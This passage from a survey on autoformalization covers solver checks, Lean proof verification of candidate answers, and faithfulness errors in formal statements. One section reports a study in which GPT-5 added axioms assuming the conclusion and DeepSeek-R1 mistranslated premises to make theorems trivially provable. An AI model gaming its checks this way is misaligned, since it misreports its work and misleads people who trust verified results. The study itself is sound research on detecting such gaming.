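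Current models are much stronger, so these scores are out of date. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from September 2026 on nine sets of word problems and other short reasoning tasks. A single translation by Claude Opus 4.7 led to the right answer 83% of the time, compared with 54% for the smaller Qwen3-32B.

Ganguly and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the translations themselves. One of their examples is "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed." This could mean that every hard worker in either subject succeeds, or that everyone in math does, along with the hard workers in physics. A model that is unsure may produce both versions when asked repeatedly. The team counted how often each grammar rule of the solver's language appeared in a model's programs. If the options at some point in the grammar have probabilities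 p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy there is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

It is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and 1 if it splits evenly between two choices. "Grammar entropy" is the average over all such points, weighted by how often each occurs.

The team scored each warning sign by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong program looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Grammar entropy reached 0.74 for o3-mini on StrategyQA, but only 0.54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on ProofWriter. The paper's most striking result is 0.93 for o3-mini on ProofWriter, where discarding the most uncertain 10% of programs removed every error. That result is very weak evidence of how well the method works, because the reported error rate before discarding was 1.06%, which corresponds to one wrong program in 94.

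The StrategyQA result is more informative. Using a combination of signals to discard the most uncertain tenth of cases cut o3-mini's error rate from 22% to about 16%. Checking whether several translations gave the same verdict worked about as well as grammar entropy.

Two translations can give the same verdict and still mean different things. For example, x − y = 4 and x − y = 2 are both satisfiable alongside x + y = 10. If a correct translation already exists, the solver can check whether a new one is equivalent to it. Two sets of constraints, A and B, are equivalent if "A and not B" and "B and not A" are both unsatisfiable. In the example, x = 6, y = 4 satisfies only the second version, so the solver finds that the two differ. This check misses errors when both versions are unsatisfiable. Singh and colleagues give the example of a reference translation that requires x = 0, x = 1 and y =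 2. A translation that leaves out y = 2 counts as equivalent because no values satisfy either one.

Singh and colleagues found that 260 of the 950 model-written translations in a benchmark had the same verdict as the reference but a different meaning by this test. Some may be acceptable, since a translation can include a condition that the reference wrongly left out. A panel of three Claude models accepted about half of the 70 such translations it was shown. The team then trained a model to spot mismatches without seeing the reference. It scored an AUROC of 0.96 on the benchmark, but only 0.68 at predicting the panel's opinion on a set of disputed cases. It had evidently learned to predict whether a translation agrees with the reference, which doesn't always agree with the problem.

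Most new problems have no reference translation. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a check that doesn't need one. A model translates a text into logic, translates the result back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. Z3 compares the two logical versions. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, every comparison took less than a second. In ratings by a separate language model, the English drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much for rules that failed the comparison as for rules that passed.

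Agreement still doesn't prove that the translation is right, because a misreading can survive the round trip. If a model misreads a problem and writes x − y = 2, it will probably describe this equation correctly as "a difference of 2" and then write x − y = 2 again. When Singh and colleagues tried round-trip translation on part of their data, it did little better than chance (0.58). The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) calls solver feedback "rigorous but partial". Language models can judge more of the meaning, but without a guarantee. Translation into Lean has the same problem.

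### Can the solver itself be wrong?

Users still find wrong results in Z3, according to *Who Watches the Provers?* (March 2026) by Leonardo de Moura, who wrote Z3 with Nikolaj Bjørner and later created Lean. A copy of Z3's code repository contains instructions for an automated agent, the *soundness bug detector*, that reruns reported cases on the current version and posts the outcome.

A `sat` verdict is easy to check, because anyone can put x = 7 and y = 3 back into the formulas. An `unsat` verdict comes with no values to test, so the user has to trust the solver's search or ask for a proof. For linear arithmetic the proof can be a short list of multipliers, much like the certificates for `linear_combination`. To rule out x < 7 in the example, write the premises as x + y − 10 = 0 and x − y − 4 = 0, and the assumption as 7 − x > 0. Multiply them by 1, 1 and 2 and add:

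(x + y − 10) + (x − y − 4) + 2(7 − x) > 0.

Everything on the left cancels, which leaves 0 > 0. The case x > 7 works the same way with the signs of the premises reversed.

Proofs for larger problems can be very long. The survey *Proofs in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* says the main challenge is to record enough information for a proof without slowing the solver down too much. The proof also needs to be checked. *Proof Reconstruction for Z3 in Isabelle/HOL* notes that people had previously checked Z3's proofs with an older version of Z3, and describes how to rebuild them in the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle's kernel then checks every step, so nobody has to trust Z3.

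Isabelle users mostly reach SMT solvers through a tool called Sledgehammer. It selects facts from Isabelle's libraries that look relevant to the statement being proved, translates them along with the statement, and sends everything to several outside provers, including SMT solvers. If a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer takes the facts that prover used, often only a handful, and searches for an Isabelle proof from them. For some SMT solvers it can also replay the solver's proof step by step. In Lean, the lean-smt tactic sends a goal to cvc5 and rebuilds the resulting proof for Lean's kernel to check.

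With either tool, a wrong `unsat` is no more dangerous than a buggy tactic. But replay sometimes fails even when the solver was right, for instance because its proof skips details that the proof assistant can't fill in before the time limit.

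## How is a whole solution translated into a proof assistant and used to choose an answer?

An SMT solver does its own searching, but a proof assistant needs a proof to check. To check a solution in Lean or Isabelle, a model first translates the problem and the proposed answer into a formal statement. A prover model, a language model or agent that searches for formal proofs, then tries to prove the statement. When a model has given several answers to the same problem, the results of these proof attempts can help choose between them.

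### One word problem with two answers

Suppose some children share 12 candies equally and each child gets 4. How many children are there? Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this problem in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*. If one solution answers 3 and another answers 6, the two formal statements can be identical except for the last number:

```lean
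theorem answer_3 (kids share : ℕ)
    (h₁ : kids * share = 12) (h₂ : share = 4) :
    kids = 3 := by
  rw [h₂] at h₁
  omega

theorem answer_6 (kids share : ℕ)
    (h₁ : kids * share = 12) (h₂ : share = 4) :
    kids = 6 := by
  sorry
```

In the first proof, `rw` turns `h₁` into `kids * 4 = 12`, and `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic over whole numbers, deduces that `kids = 3`. No proof can replace the `sorry` in the second, because it would have to cover every pair of numbers that satisfies the two hypotheses, including 3 and 4, and so would show that 3 = 6.

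If the translator forgets `h₂`, neither statement is provable, because `kids` could be any divisor of 12. The right answer is lost, but at least the wrong one doesn't pass. Other ways of writing the problem are riskier. For example, the translator could state that the proposed answer fits the conditions:

```lean
example : ∃ share : ℕ, 3 * share = 12 ∧ share = 4 :=
  ⟨4, by norm_num⟩
example : ∃ share : ℕ, 6 * share = 12 :=
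  ⟨2, by norm_num⟩
```

The first statement correctly expresses that 3 children can share 12 candies with 4 each. Replacing 3 with 6 would make it false, since 6 × 4 = 24. The second statement omits the condition that each child gets 4, so the answer 6 can be proved by giving each child 2 candies. Lean correctly accepts this proof, but 6 is still the wrong answer to the original problem.

A wrong hypothesis can make every answer provable, as contradictory premises did with the SMT solver. If the translator had written `share = 5` in the first pair of theorems, no whole number of children would satisfy `kids * 5 = 12`.

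### Why the statement has to contain an answer

"What are the real roots of x² − 4x?" is a question, so there is nothing to prove until someone supplies the roots. Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025), in *Conjecturing*, write the formal version as

{x ∈ ℝ : x² − 4x = 0} = answer.

The right answer is {0, 4}. Lean could not prove the statement above with {0} on the right, because 4 is also a root. Sivakumar and colleagues' warning that {0} would also pass as a valid but incomplete answer applies instead to a weaker statement, one that only requires every listed number to be a root. When a problem asks for all solutions, the formal statement therefore has to rule out answers that omit a solution as well as answers that include a wrong one.

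One could leave the answer blank for the prover to fill in, but the prover may then just repeat the question. Lin and colleagues give the example of finding all real x with x² = 4. The prover can fill the blank with "the set of all real x with x² = 4", and Lean will accept the proof because any set equals itself.

Sivakumar and colleagues built ConjectureBench from 457 problems in two existing benchmarks to measure how well models supply the answer themselves. They reworded the problems that gave the answer away. For example, "Show that there are at least 1991 red points" became a question about the minimum number of red points. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 then wrote formal statements, with and without the answer in the prompt, and another language model judged whether the right answer appeared in the right role. On the first try, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 78.8% of the problems when it had the answer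 and 26.7% when it didn't. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 80.3% to 30.6%. Worked examples that paired prose reasoning with pieces of Lean raised GPT-4.1's score without the answer to 55.8%.

Newer models are much better at finding answers, so the gap has probably narrowed. But a test that puts the right answer in the formal statement still leaves out the work of finding it. Both models also misused about a fifth of the answers they were given.

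### Filtering answers before a vote

A majority vote is a common way to choose among several answers. Suppose a model solves the candy problem ten times and gets 6 in six solutions and 3 in the other four. The vote picks 6, which is the wrong answer.

*Don't Trust: Verify* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) added a formal check before the vote. The system samples many solutions, translates them into Isabelle, discards those that fail the check, and votes among the rest. In the example, the six solutions that answer 6 should all fail, so 3 wins if at least one of the other four passes. The filter can also make the result worse, because it removes votes for a right answer that the prover can't prove and keeps votes for a wrong answer that a mistranslation makes provable. Zhou and colleagues also looked for statements with contradictory hypotheses.

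FANS (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025) applied the idea to Lean. *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (Feng and Shi, 2026) explains that FANS translates each candidate answer into its own Lean theorem and tries to prove it. A separate language model judges whether the theorem matches the problem, and a majority vote contributes to the final choice. MAGENTA (2026) also proves each candidate separately. Eight candidates therefore require eight translations and at least eight proof searches, although the statements may differ by only one number.

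### Sharing the work between candidates

Feng and Shi's system avoids translating most candidates separately. It translates candidates in order of the model's confidence until Lean accepts one statement as well formed, then creates the other statements by replacing the answer in that one. Sometimes a text substitution is enough, but an answer such as 3√13 has to be written as `3 * Real.sqrt 13` in Lean. For these cases, a specially trained model writes a short Python function that converts all the remaining answers.

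Feng and Shi tested the method with three models on four benchmarks, using eight candidates per problem. It needed an average of 1.2 to 1.7 translations per problem instead of eight. It also chose the right answer more often than separate translation did in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.7 to 23.3 percentage points. The largest gain was on a set of only 30 problems.

However, the system made these choices without proofs, by picking the model's most confident answer among those with a well-formed statement. `kids = 6` is just as well formed as `kids = 3`, so this test could not distinguish between the two candy answers. The gain came from keeping more of the right answers, which separate translation sometimes turned into broken Lean.

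Feng and Shi avoided proofs for the main test because their prover found too few. With one attempt per candidate, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 led to the right answer on only 4% to 31% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. About 7% of the wrong answers also received a complete proof. This rate matters because wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. With seven wrong candidates per problem, about one wrong answer receives a complete proof for every two problems on average (7 × 0.07 = 0.49).

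They also put the shared translation into a FANS-style pipeline with proofs and a vote. On MATH-500, this cut the number of translations from 4,000 to 689, and accuracy hardly changed (88.2% before and 88.6% after). On 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the version with the shared translation got one fewer right.

The proof searches still ran separately for each candidate. In October 2026, Lin and colleagues combined those too. Their prover receives all the candidates and one statement with a blank for the answer. It writes a single proof and lists the answers it predicts the proof will work for. Lean then tests only the listed answers.

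The prover can also propose its own answer, but only if all the candidates are whole numbers or finite decimals. This restriction prevents it from repeating the question, as in the x² = 4 example. Lin and colleagues found that this option raised the share of statements with an accepted proof from 6.6% to 22.3% on problems where every candidate was wrong.

On 630 contest problems, the combined search matched the accuracy of separate searches while generating about 16,400 tokens per problem instead of 104,700. It also cut Lean's checking time by more than half. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the formal statements, and four smaller models supplied eight solutions per problem. The table shows how often each method chose the right answer with the smaller of the team's two provers. When no answer had an accepted proof, both Lean methods used the majority vote instead.

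| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Lean, separate searches | Lean, combined search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.9% | 55.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.4% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 79.8% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.1% | 94.3% | 94.6% |

Lean helped the weakest model most and hardly helped the strongest. Lin and colleagues explain that their provers could mostly solve only problems that the strongest model already answered consistently. A better prover might help more, since the benefit comes from problems that are hard for the model but that the prover can solve. Depending on the prover, 0.7% to 1.2% of the answers that Lean accepted were wrong.

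The combined search can also expose some bad translations. If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts two, the formal statement must be wrong. In the candy problem without the condition on shares, this one proof works for both 3 and 6:

```lean
first
  | exact ⟨4, by norm_num⟩
  | exact ⟨2, by norm_num⟩
```

Lean tries 4 candies each and, if that fails, 2 candies each. Lin and colleagues trained the prover to look for such proofs. They found two accepted answers for 225 (6.1%) of the statements written by three smaller translation models. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator, they found bad statements for 1.8% of the problems. These figures are minimums, because a bad statement might have only one provable answer, or the prover might miss the second.

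### Carrying the written proof into the formal one

The systems above accept any proof of the statement. A proof that follows the written solution can be easier to find, and it is needed to check the solution's own reasoning. *Safe* (2025), for instance, checks each step by taking the earlier line as a premise and the next line as the goal.

Take the claim that n² + n is always even. A typical written proof factors it as n(n + 1) and points out that one of two consecutive numbers must be even. A model could turn this into a Lean outline:

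```lean
theorem even_sum (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  have h₁ : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h₂ : Even n ∨ Even (n + 1) := by sorry
  sorry
```

Each `have` states an intermediate claim, and each `sorry` marks a gap. The tactic `ring` fills the first gap, and the other two need only basic facts about even numbers. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2023) used this approach in Isabelle. The draft is an ordinary written proof, the sketch is a formal outline with gaps, and automated tools such as Sledgehammer try to fill them. The outline keeps the main steps of the argument if the model translates them correctly. Filling each gap takes a much smaller search than finding the whole proof. The tools can fill a gap in any valid way, so the details may differ from what the author had in mind.

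Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States*, write down what remains to be proved after each step. In the example, the chain could be:

1. Show that n² + n is even.
2. Show that n(n + 1) is even.
3. Nothing is left to show.

One model uses the written proof to write the chain of states in Lean. For each pair of neighbouring states, the system first tries standard tactics, then prompts DeepSeek-R1 for tactics that lead from the first state to the second. If those tactics fail, it tries again with Lean's error message in the prompt. It can also drop the rest of the chain and try to finish the proof directly.

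The team tested this on 227 problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of formal statements from contests and school mathematics. The full system proved 69.2% of them. DeepSeek-R1 alone proved 37.0% in 32 tries, and adding feedback from errors raised this to 49.8%. Some of the remaining gain probably came from the chains and some from extra attempts, since the full system could make up to 9,600 calls per problem (20 chains of 15 steps, with 32 calls per step).

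Wang and colleagues also rewrote the written proofs beforehand to suit Lean. A similar system without this step proved 62.1%. For some problems, the team told the model to ignore the written proof. In one example, the task is to prove that amc + am + mc + ac ≤ 112 when a, m and c are natural numbers that add up to 12. The written solution adds 13 to the left side, which gives (a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1), and uses the fact that a product whose factors have a fixed sum is largest when the factors are equal. The Lean proof instead tries every value from 0 to 12 for each variable, which is up to 2,197 cases. This proves the inequality but doesn't check any step of the written solution.

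*ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale et al., 2025) translates a theorem and its proof together. It uses two encoders, one for ordinary text and one for Lean, trained to give a text proof and its Lean version similar numerical codes. For each new proof, the system retrieves the five Lean proofs with the most similar codes and gives them to the translation model as examples. Lean then checks the result, and a language model judges whether the formal theorem has the same meaning as the original. If either check fails, the translation model tries to repair its output, up to five times.

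Jana and colleagues tested the system on 244 miniF2F problems with 32 tries each. They counted a theorem as matching if Gemini 2.5 Pro could write a Lean proof that it was equivalent to a reference version. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so the proof could use only a limited set of tactics that work when the statements are nearly the same. The table gives the share of problems with at least one success.

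| Version | Lean accepts the proof | Theorem also matches |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no examples | 75.0% | 40.2% |
| Original model, random examples | 93.9% | 31.6% |
| Trained with retrieved examples | 89.8% | 55.3% |
| Trained with retrieved examples, plus repair | 95.5% | 62.7% |

Random examples made Lean accept many more of the model's proofs, but they also made the model less likely to prove the right theorem. Even the full system produced no matching theorem for about a third of the problems, although the strict test may have missed some correct translations. On the first try, Lean accepted 32.8% of the proofs, and only 16.4% also had a matching theorem.

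*Visored* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write something close to ordinary mathematics. The model uses a controlled language, a restricted form of English with fixed sentence patterns such as "Let …", "Assume …" and "Then …". The Visored program works out the exact meaning of each sentence and uses a library of rules to fill in the small steps that a textbook would omit. If it can't justify a sentence, it reports where the problem is. It also rejects expressions that may be undefined. For example, it accepts 1/x only if it can show that x isn't 0, whereas Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0.

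One of the team's examples is the claim that the sum of 2k + 3 for k from 0 to n − 1 equals (n + 1)² − 1. The handwritten Lean proof needs an explicit induction, while the Visored proof states that each side equals n² + 2n and concludes that they are equal. A reader who doesn't know Lean can therefore check whether the Visored proof follows the same steps as the original solution.

Claude wrote proofs that Visored accepted for 222 of 244 problems in another part of miniF2F, including 7 of the 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team added missing rules to the library as they came up, so this wasn't a test on unseen problems. It also didn't test translating the question, because Claude received each problem's statement already in the controlled language.

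Visored checks proofs with its own solver, so a faulty rule in that solver could cause it to accept a wrong step. Visored can export accepted proofs for Lean's kernel to check, but Zhai and colleagues report that the exported version is typically about 250 times as long as a handwritten one.

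## Does the formal statement say what the problem says?

The kernel can't answer this question, because it never sees the original problem. It checks only that a proof establishes a formal statement. Whether that statement has the same meaning as the original, a property called statement faithfulness, is for someone else to check. Kevin Buzzard gives an example of what can go wrong in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). With different letters, it is:

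```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 2 < k → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

Fermat's Last Theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n > 2. A Lean version that lets x, y and z be any natural numbers is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, since a false statement can be well formed. The correct version requires x, y and z to be positive.

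At least nobody could prove that statement. It is worse when a mistranslation turns a false claim into a provable one, as can happen with subtraction. A natural number can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 to be 0 when both numbers are natural numbers:

```lean
example : (3 : ℕ) - 5 = 0 := rfl
example (a b : ℕ) : 0 ≤ a - b := Nat.zero_le _
```

Suppose a model claims that someone who has £a and spends £b can never end up in debt. This is false for a = 3 and b = 5, but the second line appears to prove it. If the translator had declared a and b to be integers, no proof would exist. Division can cause a similar error, because Lean defines x/0 as 0.

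### Kinds of mistranslation

A translation can **drop a condition**. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an AI agent translate the claim that a nonempty set of invertible real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent left out the condition that the matrices are invertible. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets all the formal conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

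Dropping a condition isn't always a mistake. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) criticize a formal statement about linear maps for omitting the textbook's assumption that a space has finite dimension, which they say the theorem needs. But the theorem holds in any dimension, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, so omitting the assumption only makes the formal version more general.

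**Adding a condition** makes a theorem weaker. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) found several added conditions in their own AI-written formalization of a textbook. For example, one theorem assumes a bound on the size of a matrix that the textbook does not assume.

The translator can also **change the domain**, the kind of object the theorem covers. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a linear algebra book that says early on that its vector spaces may be real or complex. The formal version of a later exercise covers only complex ones. A reader could not have detected this error from the exercise alone.

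**Contradictory conditions** make every conclusion provable. In CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, an earlier version of one statement described N as the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But 0 counts as a period in Lean, because shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so no positive N can meet that requirement.

Some translations are incomplete. One theorem in Meek and colleagues' textbook covers n × n matrices for every n, but the Lean version covers only n = 1 to n = 7, with a separate theorem for each. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers. Buzzard reports that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

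Finally, the translator can get the **logic** wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum. That is, there is a point x with f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. If the translator puts "for every y" first, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x)". Lean accepts proofs of both statements, but the second is trivially true because x can equal y.

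The original problem may itself be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an incorrect problem in ProverBench, another benchmark. The problem concerns integers satisfying x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It defines u = y − 2x and gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For n = 0, this gives x = 1 and u = 0, so y = 2, but then the left side of the original equation is 4 and the right side is 8. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the solution formula should have had u + x√3 on the left.

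### How common are these errors?

Zhang and colleagues tested translation into Lean on 227 statements from four university textbooks. Their agent used GPT-5.2 and could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 198 of the statements (87.2%), but two model judges accepted only 131 (57.7%) as faithful. Human reviewers read the 67 compiled translations that the judges rejected, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled didn't match the textbook.

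Lean's error messages account for much of this gap. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. An agent can remove an error by changing what the statement means, and Lean cannot detect that change.

Newer models seem to make far fewer mistakes. With no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced code that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, as judge, accepted 83.3% for each. Two other reviews, by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors and the other 50 to mistakes by the judge, faulty or ambiguous textbook statements, or both. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because Opus was reviewing some of its own work,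 the review procedure had missed about one error in six in an earlier test, and nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

A judge's rejections become less reliable as translations improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so 8% of its rejections are correct.

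Whole books may be harder to formalize faithfully than single statements. Meek and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro compare three large AI-written formalizations with their sources. It judged that 18% of 1,438 statements in RepoProver, a formalization of a combinatorics textbook, differed from the book. In the team's own numerical analysis project, it judged that 42% of 95 statements differed, although the project contained no `sorry` and no added axioms. The team suggests that the rate was higher because Mathlib covers much less of numerical analysis. The rate for a third project, M2F, was 25% of 1,864, but this is weak evidence about faithfulness to the original books because the judge mostly compared the Lean code with M2F's own descriptions of it. Two of the researchers rechecked 20 verdicts on their own project. They agreed with 18 and found the judge too strict in the other two.

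Benchmarks contain such errors too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems including many duplicates. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, many of which may be harmless, such as a division whose denominator the checker couldn't show to be nonzero. In 398 cases the checks confirmed a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory conditions. Half of those defects were axioms in ProverBench that a prover could cite instead of writing a proof.

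These defects can raise or lower a prover's score. The team corrected 20 faulty statements that two provers had failed to prove, and one prover then solved 3 of them and the other solved 2. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, pass rates fell after other researchers corrected statements that were too weak.

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 635 published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. None contained `sorry`, and all passed the kernel check. But an automatic comparison of the formal and informal statements flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's items on the miniF2F test set as mismatched. The comparison used a general-purpose measure of text similarity, so this figure is only a rough estimate. It is close to a rate that experts had found, but the two methods may have flagged different problems. The audit also found that the published "proofs" of a third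 system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were the benchmark statements with `sorry` in place of each proof.

### Do models change the statement to get a proof?

A model that writes both the statement and the proof could change the statement to make it easy to prove. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) call this formalization gaming and define it as a mistranslation that makes a proof possible when a faithful translation would not, whether or not the model "meant" to do it.

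GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic problems from ordinary English into Lean, turning each problem's premises into axioms and its conclusion into a theorem. In the "unified" runs, a model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. Sometimes the model was told to prove the conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false. Some prompts also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. If the premises are consistent and the translation is faithful, at most one of the two runs can succeed.

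The team found no systematic gaming in the unified runs. A model that couldn't prove what the prompt asked for usually reported failure. On the 203 problems from FOLIO, a dataset of human-written logic problems, each combination of model and prompt produced proofs in both directions for only 7 to 11 problems. Most of these were faulty, usually because their premises contradicted each other. After the team removed the faulty ones, 0 to 4 remained.

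The results were worse when the team split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing either. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs, most often by assuming the conclusion. It tended to do this after failed attempts at a proof. Comparing the files from the two stages easily catches the added axioms.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first stage, which comparing the files can't catch. In one problem, one premise was that someone had won at a certain place, and the conclusion was that they had won at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a win at the event, after noting in its reasoning that this would "make the theorem trivial". GPT-5 translated the premise correctly. It couldn't finish the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom,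 but then answered "uncertain".

Kim and colleagues relied on another model to classify most of the suspicious cases, and it missed at least one error, in which DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. There may be more gaming than the team could detect, and the results for these two 2025 models may not apply to current ones.

### How well do the remedies work?

Mohammad and Sheikh tested several ways to catch bad translations without a correct version for comparison. They took correct Lean statements and altered some by fixed rules, such as dropping a condition or swapping "for every" and "there is". The table shows how many of the altered statements each method caught while wrongly flagging 2% to 3% of the faithful ones.

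| Method | Altered statements caught |
|---|---|
| Check that the statement compiles | 11.4% |
| Try to prove the statement | 41.2% |
| Translate it back into English and compare | 58.9% |
| Ask a model to judge it | 63.3% |
| Probe it with related claims | 89.6% |

In the last method, a model writes claims that should or should not follow from the original theorem, and Lean tries to derive each one from the formal statement. Suppose the theorem is that a continuous function on a closed interval is uniformly continuous. If the translator omits "closed", the formal statement implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1. The original theorem doesn't imply this false claim, so deriving it in Lean reveals the translation error.

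The 89.6% is probably optimistic, because the team designed its probes to catch the same four kinds of error it had put into the test. On 384 translations by a model, the results of probing still matched experts' judgments better than a model judge's did (0.77 against 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Probing can also miss a wrong translation that is itself true, such as the swapped version of the theorem about maximums. The claims it tests follow from the correct theorem, so they are true too, and a good enough prover can prove them without using the formal statement. The bad translation then passes. Probing can catch such errors only when its 30-second proof searches fail, so it might catch fewer of them with a stronger prover.

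**Model judges** vary a good deal. Zhang and colleagues used a strict pair. When it assessed translations by another system, Aristotle, human reviewers agreed with 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 4 of its 7 rejections of code that compiled. GPT-5.2 did much worse when Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked it to look for specific types of error in 92 problems. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

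Feng and colleagues set a harder test, in which a model had to find every defect and mark the exact phrases involved. GPT-6 Astra scored best at finding defects, but it found all of them in only 34.3% of the defective statements. When the team withheld the surrounding text, which made some statements ambiguous, the model recognized only 28.2% of those as ambiguous.

Meek and colleagues found almost the same overall error rates with **back-translation** (19%, 26% and 40%) as with a direct judge (18%, 25% and 42%). But the two methods disagreed on about a quarter of the individual statements, so the similar totals don't show that either method identifies the faulty statements correctly.

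If a trusted formal version already exists, a program can try to prove that the new one is **equivalent to it**. Plain logical equivalence is too weak a test, because any two provable statements pass it. In an example from *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026), Lean can prove that 5 is prime if and only if √2 is irrational:

```lean
example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
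  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => by norm_num⟩
```

Each half of the proof ignores its assumption and proves the other fact directly.

The BEq method is designed to avoid this by limiting the tactics a proof may use and checking that the proof mentions the other statement. It rarely accepts a wrong translation but misses many right ones. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports that BEq recognized 46.7% of the correct translations on miniF2F and 16.3% on ProofNet. BEq+, from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), uses more ways to find a proof.

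Li and colleagues instead specify which steps can turn one statement into the other, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting a term with an equation from Mathlib. On 1,303 pairs of statements, their search program recognized 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and accepted no pairs that weren't equivalent. BEq+ recognized 61.8%, and 95.8% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. Before calculating these figures, the team changed 102 of the human labels from "equivalent" to "not equivalent", mostly for pairs that their own program had rejected. That could have favoured their program, but it also did better than BEq+ with the original labels.

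The restrictions matter more as provers improve. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for any equivalence proof that compiled, it produced one for about two in five of the pairs that were not equivalent. A program that audited the proofs' steps rejected them all. But a new translation will still pass if it repeats a mistake in the trusted version, and most new problems have no trusted version.

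**Human reading** is still the standard for judging the other methods, but people miss errors and disagree. The three reviewers of the matrix translation that lacked an assumption about inverses gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed formal statements of theorems from 50 research papers. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the team confirmed and fixed. In seven other cases, the models found that the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

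Faulty formal statements of open problems are harder to catch, because nobody has a proof that might expose the error. By October 2026, the Formal Conjectures project contained 3,604 formal statements and had made 511 corrections to faulty ones. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test on conjectures about integer sequences, reduces the risk of faulty statements by using problems that mostly need only whole numbers and basic operations.

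A surprisingly easy proof can also be a sign that the formal statement differs from the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how the AI system Aristotle solved problem 124 in a database of Paul Erdős's problems, but in a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) reports automatic attempts to prove or refute its 200 formal statements. All the attempts failed, which makes it less likely that any of the statements is trivially true or false.

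### Statements that need thousands of lines of definitions

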